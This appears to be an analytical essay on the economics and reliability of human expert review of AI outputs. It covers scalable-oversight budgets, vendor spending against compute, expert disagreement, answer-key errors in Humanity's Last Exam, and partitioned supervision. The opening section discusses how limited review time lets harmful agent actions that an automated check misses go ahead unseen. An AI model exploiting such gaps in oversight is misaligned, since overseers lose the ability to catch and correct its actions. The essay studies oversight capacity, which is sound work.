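An AI agent working on a software project may take thousands of actions a day, and nobody will pay a programmer to study each one for an hour. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that research on scalable oversight should focus more on this problem. He thinks the more central case is one where a person could judge any one of the AI's actions given enough time, but there are too many for most to get that time. People usually justify the research with a different case, in which a very capable AI's actions are too subtle for any human to understand.

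The developer therefore has to decide how much to spend on each action, and the amount determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can catch. Suppose it has $1 million to review a million actions. Reviewers paid $150 an hour can spend 24 seconds on each. If an automated check picks out the most suspicious 1%, they can spend 40 minutes on each of those, but they have no time for the other 99%, so any harmful action the check misses goes ahead without a person seeing it.

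Some actions might be so subtle that judging one properly would use up the whole project's budget. For these, it makes no practical difference whether people can't understand the action or can't afford to. But Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early models that are not much smarter than people. Reviewers given 24 seconds could easily miss a dangerous action by such a model, but it seems implausible that they would still miss it if they could spend the project's whole budget on it.

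If Shlegeris is right, an oversight method can be valuable even if it doesn't let people judge anything they couldn't judge before. For example, if a tool lets a programmer find the same faults in ten minutes instead of an hour, the programmer can review six times as many changes for the same money.

One critic asked what it would mean to understand a single action, since a left turn by an AI solving a maze makes sense only as part of the whole route. A defender of the argument replied with the example of an AI that fixes a bug and submits the new code for approval. The reviewer has to know what the fix was for, how it affects the rest of the program and what the tests cover, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix. For the maze, it is probably enough to check where the route ends and how long it is. Reviewing finished work also reduces the cost, because a developer that reviews each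 completed fix pays for far fewer reviews than one that reviews every command.

The argument applies well to software, contracts and translation, because an expert who spends more hours usually finds more faults. It applies less well when the judgement depends on events that reviewers can't speed up, such as the effects of a new diet.

### Throughput and delay

Shlegeris also points out that a review process can fail in two ways. Its throughput may be too low, meaning the budget buys too few judgements of the required quality, or its delay may be too long, so verdicts arrive too late to be useful.

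Hiring more people shortens the delay without changing the wage bill, but the developer has to recruit and train them. The 1,980 hours of GDPval judging would take 50 experts about four weeks at ten hours a week each, while 200 experts could finish in about one. The delay can't fall below the time a single judgement takes, such as the three hours a lawyer might need to read a contract.

A four-week delay may be acceptable when testing a finished model, but it is much worse when an agent has to wait for approval before it can continue. If an agent could finish a job in an hour but needs 20 approvals that take an hour each, the job takes 21 hours. The developer could keep experts on call to get faster approvals, but an expert who is available for eight hours and spends two of them judging costs four times as much per judgement as one who judges for all eight.

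Delay also affects training when the developer collects labels while the model is learning. By the time the labels arrive, the model may have changed and no longer give the kind of answers the experts labelled. If it has since started to invent court cases, for example, those labels will not train it to stop. Developers can train more slowly, or use a reward model or an automated judge while they wait. Both substitutes are faster than experts but may repeat the experts' mistakes and add their own.

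### Fewer, dearer labels

With a fixed budget, a developer can buy many cheap labels or fewer expensive ones. Suppose it wants to know which of two versions of a model is right more often, and its evaluators judge each answer correctly with probability *p*. If a share *x* of a version's answers are right, the evaluators approve

px + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x

If evaluators are right with probability *p*, their mistakes multiply the measured difference between the two versions by 2*p* − 1. When one version is right ten percentage points more often than the other, evaluators who are 90% accurate will show a gap of eight points, and evaluators who are 70% accurate will show a gap of four. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many labels, so the more accurate evaluators are better value unless the others cost less than a quarter as much per label.

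The price difference has to be larger if the developer needs a reliable verdict on one particular output, such as a dosing table that a hospital is about to adopt. A majority vote needs nine independent evaluators with 70% accuracy to match one evaluator with 90% accuracy.

By the first calculation, the assessors in the translation study were good value for comparing translation systems. Professionals agreed with each other on the better translation 75.3% of the time, and assessors agreed with professionals 68.0% of the time. One professional judgement was therefore worth about two from assessors, but it cost seven and a half times as much.

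All these sums assume that evaluators make mistakes at random. If most of them share a mistake, as in the home-office example, one $150 verdict from a tax adviser is worth more than a thousand of their $5 labels. To find out whether they do, the developer can have experts judge a small random sample of the outputs and check whether the cheaper evaluators' mistakes tend to favour the same kind of answer.

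More expensive labels are also worth buying when each one will be used many times. Popov and colleagues put a few marked translations in a model's instructions as examples, then scored how well the errors it marked matched the professionals', out of 100. Without examples, the model scored 39.3. Examples from a public translation competition, whose annotators had spent only about a minute on each text, lowered the average score to 37.0. Two examples that several professionals had marked and discussed together raised it to 44.8, and the cost of two such examples is trivial when a model uses them to judge 10,000 texts. The researchers had also chosen those two to cover many kinds of error, so the care taken over the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

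Choosing carefully which outputs to label can save money too. Unell and colleagues measured how closely an automated judge agrees with people. They first had several other models score every output, which is cheap. They then drew 20 random samples and picked the one in which the judge's agreement with those models was closest to its agreement with them across all outputs. People labelled only that sample. On average, this method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than a single random sample to reach the same accuracy. In the medical example, 25 labels gave as accurate an estimate as 50 and saved $1,041.67.

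A participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's argument suggested that larger models may learn more from each label, in which case developers should buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each. The $15 million that pays for 100,000 one-hour judgements would also pay for 1,000 judgements of 100 hours each. A hundred hours is enough for several specialists to study an output separately, look up what they don't know and discuss their differences. But 1,000 labels spread over GDPval's 44 occupations would be only about 23 per occupation, and each wrong label would make up a hundred times as large a share of the training data.

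## Is expert labour a large enough expense to hold developers back?

Few university groups could pay $15 million for a set of labels. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's operating expenses for July to September at $17.5 billion, more than a thousand times that amount. Researchers disagree about whether human labels limit AI progress, partly because they compare the cost of labels with different things.

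### The estimate that labels cost more than compute

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that labels cost about 3.1 times as much as compute (the computer time used in training) in 2024. Their total for labels was the estimated combined revenue of the main data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. Their total for compute was the sum of the reported costs of leading models, of which they named six, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They concluded that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continued.

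Revenue figures allow a rough reconstruction of Zhu and Kang's sum. In 2024, Scale's revenue was about $870 million and Surge's was about $1.2 billion, according to a Forbes figure repeated in Huxiu's article on the data industry. Together they made about $2.07 billion, and Mercor was still tiny. If Zhu and Kang used similar figures, the six training runs cost around $670 million in total, an average of about $110 million each.

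The labels total includes everything the vendors sold that year to any customer, while the compute total includes only the final training runs of the six models, none of which came from Google. Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that they left out the research before a final run and the cost of building the hardware. The comparison also excludes researchers' salaries.

One of their own examples shows how much the final run leaves out. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model with $500,000 of compute and about 140,000 examples. If a person had labelled every example for $100, the labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute. The price is reasonable, but MiniMax did not disclose what it paid, and another model may have produced some of the labels. The research group Epoch AI has broken down the spending of MiniMax and two other developers:

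| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |

Even $14 million for labels would have been only a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research compute in those nine months. Payments to data vendors presumably belong in the last row, along with all the salaries. If so, none of the three companies can have spent more on labels than on research compute. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections, and the $4.1 billion may include some spending on data.

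Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure makes more sense as an average of the companies' growth rates than as growth in total spending. If total spending had grown that much, vendors would have earned only about $24 million in 2023, which is implausible for an industry that already included Scale. An average can be much higher because if three large vendors double their revenue and a fourth grows from $1 million to $100 million, the average growth is 26-fold, although total spending has only about doubled. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor largely drove the 88-fold figure and that they don't expect such rates to continue. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $34.6 million a year later, still under 2% of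 what Scale and Surge earned in 2024.

Their argument works better for small developers. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took only $360 of compute. Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 annotations cost about $60,000. Even if that is ten times too high, the labels would still have cost about 17 times as much as the compute. Foody writes in Mercor's November announcement that a company starting from a capable open model can train it further with a fraction of the resources a leading developer needs. For such a company, expert labels may well be the largest expense.

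In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) studied 64 models and estimated that paying people to write all the training text from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The estimate concerns what developers ought to pay. They don't currently pay it, so this expense can't be what holds them back.

### Would a cap on labelling slow progress?

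Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2026 that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having human experts label or write individual pieces of data. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites a Time investigation that found the largest developers each spend roughly $1 billion a year on human data. If that figure is right, Greenblatt is claiming that these developers could cut this spending by about 90% and still progress more than 75% as fast.

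The 25% is a judgement, but a simple model shows what would have to be true for it to hold. Economists often describe the output from two inputs as

progress = L^a × R^(1 − a)

Here *L* is the amount of labelling, *R* is everything else that goes into research, and *a* is the share of the research budget that a well-run company would spend on labels. Cutting *L* to a tenth multiplies progress by 0.1^a:

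| Labels as a share of the research budget | Slowdown from a 90% cut |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 12.5% | 25% |
| 30% | 50% |

Under this model, Greenblatt is right if labels make up less than an eighth of the research budget. OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). A billion dollars would be about 5% of that. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a lower figure, an internal forecast of $500 million in one year for acquiring training data, which may include licences for published text. But the model assumes that extra compute and researchers can partly make up for missing labels, and the slowdown would be worse where they can't.

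Greenblatt's main reason is that developers spend much more on researchers, and especially on compute for experiments, than on labels. Greenblatt also distinguishes paying for data from paying for research into data. For example, the people who improve the filtering of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, need almost no understanding of the individual passages, so a cap on labelling would not affect their work.

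Another reason is that AI speeds up the production of data. Greenblatt thinks that the practice environments used in reinforcement learning have improved mainly because of better models and research, and only secondarily because of spending on human labour. Huxiu reports that the vendor Handshake is also developing an automated grader, called Gandalf, to reduce its reliance on people.

Mercor's forecasts also suggest a smaller role for human labour. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earned 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year"; 茄子, 2026) puts Mercor's gross margin at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. At 56%, contractors could receive at most 44% of revenue, compared with about two thirds now. Mercor could also raise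 its margin by charging more or paying experts less, so the forecast is only weak evidence that it expects to automate the work. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, expects demand for experts to keep growing because each generation of models needs harder tasks. Lord has an interest in saying so, but Handshake's sales have grown quickly so far.

Greenblatt also argues that most labelling depends more on generally decent judgement than on having more expertise than the model. If that is right, developers could save a lot of money by hiring sensible generalists, and they would have little reason to offer civil rights lawyers the $400 an hour that PYMNTS reported. But they may want those lawyers to write difficult tasks, which takes more knowledge than judging the answers.

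The last reason is that skills seem to transfer between fields. Greenblatt says Anthropic does not appear to hire many mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models are good at mathematics and computer security and still improving. But transfer is hardest to demonstrate in these fields, because results can be checked automatically. Training can reward a proof that passes a proof checker or an attempted break-in that works, so the models may have learned from these checks rather than from labels in other fields. Progress in law or medicine without specialist labels would be stronger evidence. Greenblatt accepts that transfer may depend on having labels in at least some fields.

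### Vendors' revenue and compute in 2026

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. AI developers paid about 91% of it, or $559 million. Contractors received about two thirds of the revenue, or roughly $410 million.

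EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's spending on compute for the same six months, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives the figure for the following quarter. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified about the company's plans for the year.

| | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
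| Mercor's revenue from all customers | First half of 2026 | $0.6 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |
| OpenAI's compute (expected) | All of 2026 | $50 billion |

Much of this compute is used to serve customers rather than for research. But even if only a third of Anthropic's first-half spending went on research, that would be about $3 billion, more than five times what all model makers together paid Mercor.

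Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October. Handshake's AI business brings in about $1 billion a year and pays 60–70% of that to experts. If Scale and Surge still earned what they did in 2024, the four companies would take in about $6 billion a year. That is about 7% of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone are now spending on compute, at a combined rate of about $90 billion a year.

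The 2026 figures count against Greenblatt's point that spending on data isn't growing very fast. Mercor's annualised revenue quadrupled in ten months, from $760 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Mercor may have won some of its business from competitors, so the whole market has probably grown more slowly. Still, the labels' share of spending isn't clearly shrinking.

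Anthropic's accounts also suggest that it finds compute scarce. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic says this compute costs significantly more than compute bought under multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion is more than Mercor would earn from all its customers in a year at October's rate.

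Only part of the vendors' revenue comes from evaluation. Mercor's experts also write tasks, documents and rubrics, and there seem to be no public figures that separate this work from judging outputs. The totals above are therefore upper limits on what these vendors earn from evaluation.

Chinese developers' spending offers a rough comparison with Greenblatt's cap. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, an average of $83 million each, which is a little under the cap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its computer-security index, made by Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Chinese developers also buy data at home and have much less compute, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from spending less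 on labels.

### When higher pay doesn't produce more judges

A developer can be limited by its budget for experts or by the number of experts available. In most fields, higher pay attracts people who would otherwise have done something else, but a narrow specialism may have few people left to recruit.

Suppose 200 people in the world can judge a certain kind of work. A developer offers $150 an hour, and 20 of them agree to work five hours a week, so it gets 100 hours for $15,000. If it doubles the rate and ten more people agree, it gets 150 hours for $45,000, which means the extra 50 hours cost $600 each. A large developer would hardly notice the expense. But even if all 200 specialists agreed, it would get only 1,000 hours a week, and higher pay couldn't increase that unless more people learned the field or the specialists gave up more of their other work.

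The general supply of professionals looks ample, since only a small fraction of Mercor's five million experts work in any one week. Shortages are more likely in specific jobs. When a developer finds that its model can't handle some task in the oil and gas industry, Handshake has to find people who have done that exact job and learn what they do all day. The files and software they used also matter. Programmers have left a huge public record of their work on the code-sharing site GitHub, but petroleum engineers have nothing comparable. Experts can recreate the missing material, but this takes hours they could have spent judging answers.

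Qualified people may be harder to find than money for reviewing the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups. Even at $400 an hour, the roughly 56 hours needed to read its definitions would cost only $22,400, yet Kevin Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Very few people know both Lean and the sporadic groups well enough to do the work, though perhaps nobody had offered to pay for it either.

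## What if the experts disagree, or no one expert knows enough?

A developer could pay two people who know both Lean and the sporadic groups $400 an hour each and still get different verdicts. How often experts disagree depends heavily on what they have to decide.

### Agreement on three kinds of task

Three benchmarks of professional work used experts in different ways. In GDPval, experts compared whole pieces of work, such as legal memos. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark in which experts checked outputs against detailed rubrics. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, 2026) built BusinessCaseBench from business-school case studies and asked three people who had marked such work before to score some of the answers.

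| Benchmark | What each expert decides | How often two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better, or that they tie | 71% |
| MKA | Whether an output meets one criterion | 99.8% |
| BusinessCaseBench | What percentage score an answer deserves | 46.7% of pairs were within ten points |

These figures can't be used to rank the tasks, because each measures something different. Patwardhan and colleagues count half an agreement when one GDPval expert prefers a piece of work and the other calls it a tie. The 71% therefore includes partial agreement as well as identical verdicts, and two people choosing at random among "better", "worse" and "tie" would reach 56%. The figure also depends on which models were tested, because agreement was higher for weaker ones, whose work was easier to tell from a person's.

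Experts can also agree on which answer is better but not on the scores, or the reverse. Suppose one professor gives two answers 80 and 70, and another gives them 60 and 50. Both prefer the first answer, but their scores for each answer are more than ten points apart. If one had given 72 and 70 and the other 70 and 72, their scores would be within ten points on both answers, but they would disagree about which is better.

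The biggest difference is how much somebody had decided before the judging began. An expert wrote each MKA rubric in advance. The rubrics have 71 criteria on average, and each criterion states the expected value, tolerance or property. The three judges only had to check whether the output matched. They were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria, which Singh and colleagues say is to be expected from factual checks. The test also left out the less important criteria.

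The business graders each wrote their own rubric before they marked anything. One benchmark question is whether a hospital should promote a division chief who is an excellent doctor but doesn't fit its collaborative culture. Two graders could easily disagree about what a good answer must contain. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two for the same question typically differed in length by three or four criteria. The scores therefore reflect disagreement about the standard as well as the answer. They also come from only ten answers, so the 46.7% is 14 pairs out of 30.

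MKA shows that experts can apply a colleague's rubric consistently. It doesn't show that a second expert would have written the same rubric.

### Carelessness, vague criteria and differences of opinion

Two experts may disagree because one was careless, because they read the criteria differently, or because they hold different professional opinions. Each cause needs a different remedy. Repeating items and asking for written reasons can expose careless mistakes.

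When criteria are vague, experts keep disagreeing because each applies their own reading consistently. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents that work in teams, four experts searched long transcripts for invented values. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.398. The paper attributes this to differences in how strictly each expert judged what counted as invented. For example, one might count a rounded figure as invented while another accepted it. Agreement between an automated judge and the experts' majority verdict was much higher, at 0.707, perhaps because a vote evens out strict and lenient readings.

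When experts disagree, it can be hard to tell whether they have a real dispute or the criterion is vague. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), biomedical experts recorded whether answers stated particular claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53, well below the minimum the researchers had set in advance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It ranged from 0.75 for questions about sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure rests on only 16 claims.

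Immunologists may simply disagree more than sepsis specialists. But much of the disagreement was over whether an answer stated a claim or didn't address it, which is a question of reading rather than medicine. A clearer rule for implied claims might have prevented much of it.

The business graders give better evidence of real differences of opinion, because they evidently accepted more than one reasonable way to mark an answer. After writing their own rubrics, they saw one that a model had derived from the instructor's solution. In 96% of cases they judged the two rubrics either closely aligned or different but both valid.

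Adding more judges doesn't settle this kind of dispute. Suppose 60% of lawyers consider a clause too risky to sign. A majority of a nine-lawyer panel would call it too risky 73% of the time, and a majority of a 101-lawyer panel would do so 98% of the time, although lawyers would be just as divided as before. Recording the 60–40 split, or rewarding answers that tell the client why lawyers differ, is more informative.

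### What extra judges buy

When there is a correct verdict, extra judges can help to find it. Suppose two judges choose between two answers. Each is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is correct, and their mistakes are independent. Their rate of agreement *a* then follows the same formula as for one evaluator who judges an item twice:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for *p* gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

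Suppose two equally accurate judges choose between two answers and make their errors independently. If they agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. They would also agree 71% of the time if each were right only about 18% of the time.

A majority of three is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

The table extends this to larger panels. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a GDPval review costs $86 on average. They based this on median wages and say it probably understates what such experienced people cost. The last column assumes that 10% of outputs contain a fault that none of the judges has learned to notice, so every judge gets those wrong. On the other 90%, the judges make independent mistakes at a rate that keeps overall agreement at 71%.

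| Judges | Cost per output | Majority right if mistakes are independent | Majority right if judges share some mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $86 | 82% | 72% |
| 3 | $258 | 92% | 80% |
| 5 | $430 | 96% | 85% |
| 7 | $602 | 98% | 87% |

Even when judges make mistakes independently, the gains from adding more judges shrink quickly. Going from one judge to three prevents about nine wrong verdicts per hundred outputs and costs roughly $1,800 for each one prevented, while going from five to seven prevents two, at about $8,700 each.

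When judges share mistakes, no panel, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time. Three such judges do slightly worse than a single judge whose mistakes are independent of everyone else's. Any two judges agree 71% of the time in both columns, so a developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which column applies. The developer could find out by planting known faults or by adding a judge with different training. For a medical answer, a pharmacist might notice a drug interaction that three surgeons all missed.

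These percentages illustrate the method and are not estimates of how accurate GDPval's experts are. The 71% figure includes half credit for ties, and some of the tasks may have no single correct verdict.

### Adjudication, discussion and clearer rules

Once two judges agree, a third can't change the majority, so the developer can call the third only when the first two disagree, which in this example is 29% of the time. This gives the same verdicts as a full panel of three, but each output needs an average of 2.29 judgements instead of 3 and costs $197 instead of $258.

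This is a simple form of adjudication, in which another person settles a disagreement. The adjudicator can also be a more senior expert who reads both judges' reasons. If judges make mistakes independently, more than half of the three-judge panel's wrong verdicts are on outputs on which the first two judges disagreed. An adjudicator who always got those right would raise the accuracy from 92% to 97%. The other 3% would still be wrong, because both judges made the same mistake and nobody called the adjudicator. This happens more often when judges share mistakes.

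The judges can also settle a disagreement themselves. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, human annotators labelled each rubric item independently, then resolved their disagreements to produce the reference labels. At GDPval's rates, a half-hour discussion between two judges costs about $47. If 29% of outputs need one, that adds an average of about $14 per output.

Discussion works well when one expert has missed something the other can point out. It is less reliable when a junior doctor defers to a consultant because of rank. If the experts label independently first, the developer at least has a record of what each one thought. That record is worth keeping because later users can't tell from the resolved labels which items the experts disagreed about.

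Clearer criteria prevent some disagreements, but most of the cost comes before the model produces any output. For each of MKA's 200 tasks, an expert spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the task and writing the rubric. That is 600 to 1,600 hours, or $60,000 to $160,000 at $100 an hour. A second expert also reviewed every task.

Experts may not agree closely even after careful preparation. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. After several rounds of practice in applying the ratings consistently, agreement between two experts was only moderate, with kappas from 0.45 to 0.64. Even with a rule that a good mediator acknowledges both sides, somebody has to decide whether a particular sentence does so.

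Criteria that everyone applies in the same way can also fail to test what matters in the task. A rubric for a sales forecast might check 70 figures without testing whether the company could make enough products to meet the forecast. Patel and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their benchmark, whose scoring doesn't check for false statements outside the rubric. If the rubric contains an error, three judges who apply it carefully will agree on the wrong verdict.

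### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Answer keys written by experts can contain many such errors. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, organised *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark intended to be too hard for AI models of the time. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Few people can check the official answer to one of them, which asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird.

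In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit used one of FutureHouse's agents and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

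The way the organisers chose questions probably explains much of this. They accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and models are especially likely to be marked wrong when the official answer is itself wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer. If models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions and never match a wrong official answer, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones survive, so 21% of the exam is faulty. That share rises as models improve, reaching 34% if they correctly answer 90% of the sound questions.

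The experts who reviewed the questions were supposed to catch such errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Properly checking a claim about hummingbird tendons could mean finding and reading several anatomy papers.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The exam's organisers ran their own review and by September 2025 had revised their paper to report a disagreement rate of 18% on a subset of health-related questions. That rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert makes an answer count as disputed. Much of the gap between the organisers' figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from the rule for counting errors. A conflicting paper also doesn't prove that an official answer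 is wrong, since the paper may be mistaken.

Even at the lower figure, with 18% of the answers wrong, a chemist who got every question right would score only 82%, and a model could score 90% only by matching some of the errors. However, the audit covered only about an eighth of the exam, and its error rate may not apply to fields such as mathematics, where an answer is often easier to confirm.

### When a question spans several fields

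A hard question may also need more knowledge than any single expert has. A patient's chest pain might come from the heart, the lungs, the stomach or a strained muscle. A cardiologist may be able to rule out the heart without knowing which of the other three is the cause.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from answers like the cardiologist's. Their method applies to questions with a fixed set of options, exactly one of which is correct, and a specialist for each option. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A yes identifies the correct option, while a no, which the researchers call a complementary label, only rules one out.

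The model was wrong if it chose an option that the specialist rejected, but it may also have been wrong if it chose a different one. The share of questions on which the model avoids the rejected option is therefore higher than its accuracy, though there is a simple correction.

Let *K* be the number of options, *A* the model's accuracy and *q* the probability that the model avoids the rejected option. There are two cases:

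1. The model is right, with probability *A*. The specialist never rejects the correct option, so the model always avoids the rejected one.
2. The model is wrong, with probability 1 − *A*. The rejected option is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones, so the model has chosen it with probability 1/(K − 1) and avoided it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1).

Adding the two cases gives

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

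and solving for *A* gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With the four possible causes of chest pain, the formula becomes A = 3q − 2. Suppose the developer asks one randomly chosen specialist about each of 400 patients. The specialist's field matches the true cause a quarter of the time, so about 100 say yes and 300 say no. If the model avoided the cause the specialist ruled out in 270 of those 300 cases, *q* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

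Counting gives the same result. The specialists caught 30 wrong answers. Each wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of being caught, so there were probably about 90, which leaves about 210 right answers out of 300.

### How many rejections it takes

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of *n* known answers, it needs

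n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

rejections. For a model that is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, that is 386 rejections for every 100 known answers. With 16 options and a model that is right only 20% of the time, it is 7,100.

In the chest-pain example, the estimate from the 300 rejections has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. The 100 patients whose specialist said yes provide a separate estimate, with a standard error of 4.6 points. Yin and colleagues combine the two and give more weight to the more precise one, which brings the standard error down to 3.4 points.

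The developer could instead send each patient's case to one specialist after another until it knew the answer. With four options, this takes 2.25 checks on average, because the last option must be correct once specialists have rejected the other three. The same 400 checks would settle about 178 cases, and the standard error would again be 3.4 points. For this model, partitioned supervision is therefore no more precise than this method for the same number of checks. Partitioned supervision does slightly better with more accurate models, and it is useful when some specialists are unavailable or when the same case can't go to several people. Checking each case until the answer is known, however, also shows the developer which of the model's answers were wrong.

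### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues simulated specialists instead of recruiting them. They took questions with known answers and generated the rejections that perfectly reliable specialists would have given. The table shows three of their tests, on general exam questions (MMLU-Pro), US medical licensing questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The first two estimates use 300 labels each, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimate adds several rejections for each known answer. Figures after ± are standard errors.

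| | MMLU-Pro | MedQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy on the full benchmark | 78.0% | 92.7% | 59.5% |
| Estimate from known answers | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 64.2% ± 4.4 |
| Estimate from rejections | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 59.2% ± 9.4 |
| Combined estimate | 78.0% ± 1.8 | 91.9% ± 1.1 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

The estimates from rejections are close to the true figures, but the near-perfect result on GPQA was partly luck, since the standard error was 9.4 points. The method did worse when a model had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the original set of 496 reports, the estimate from rejections was 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points, compared with 19.4% from known answers. Enlarging the set to 3,269 reports cut the standard error to 5.9 points.

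Another test involved sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and the estimates were close, at 68.8% from rejections and 70.4% from known answers. But deciding whether an abstract is about heart disease is much easier than deciding whether heart disease is making a patient ill. The tests show that the formula works when specialists are reliable, but they can't show how reliable specialists would be on questions too hard for any one of them to answer.

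Yin and colleagues also used the rejections to improve AI systems. They had two existing programs generate many ways of organising a model's work, such as listing the medical principles in an abstract before classifying it, and use the rejections to score each one. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts.

The researchers tried both the raw share *q* and the corrected accuracy as the score and reported whichever did better, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. With one of the programs, the corrected score gave better results on the abstracts (67.8% against 61.6%) but worse results on the science questions (42.4% against 47.2%). The correction can't change which of two designs scores higher on the same labels, so the differences must come from how the programs used the scores during their search, or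 from chance.

### What the method assumes

The estimate is sensitive to mistakes by the specialists. Suppose the specialists in the chest-pain example reject the correct answer 10% of the time when it lies in their field. Only about 3% of the rejections are then mistaken, but the model's estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. The formula multiplies errors in *q* by *K* − 1, so the same error in *q* shifts the estimate more when there are more options.

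The developer also has to choose the specialist at random. If it asked doctors to name the most tempting wrong diagnosis instead, they would tend to name the one that models also choose by mistake. The model's answer would then match the rejected option too often, making the estimate too low. Random choice also keeps the estimate correct even if heart disease is far more common among the patients than muscle strain.

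The hardest requirement to meet is that each question has a fixed list of options and each option belongs to one field. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can take this form. When a large online service fails, for instance, each component's engineers can say whether the fault is in their part. But real specialties overlap, and a failure may come from how two working components interact.

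A memo about buying a company doesn't fit the format. A tax adviser, an employment lawyer and an accountant can each reject it for a fault in their own part, but their separate approvals don't establish that the whole memo is sound. The tax adviser may approve a plan that depends on moving 200 employees to a new subsidiary, while the employment lawyer approves a section that assumes they stay where they are. Somebody has to read both parts to notice the conflict.

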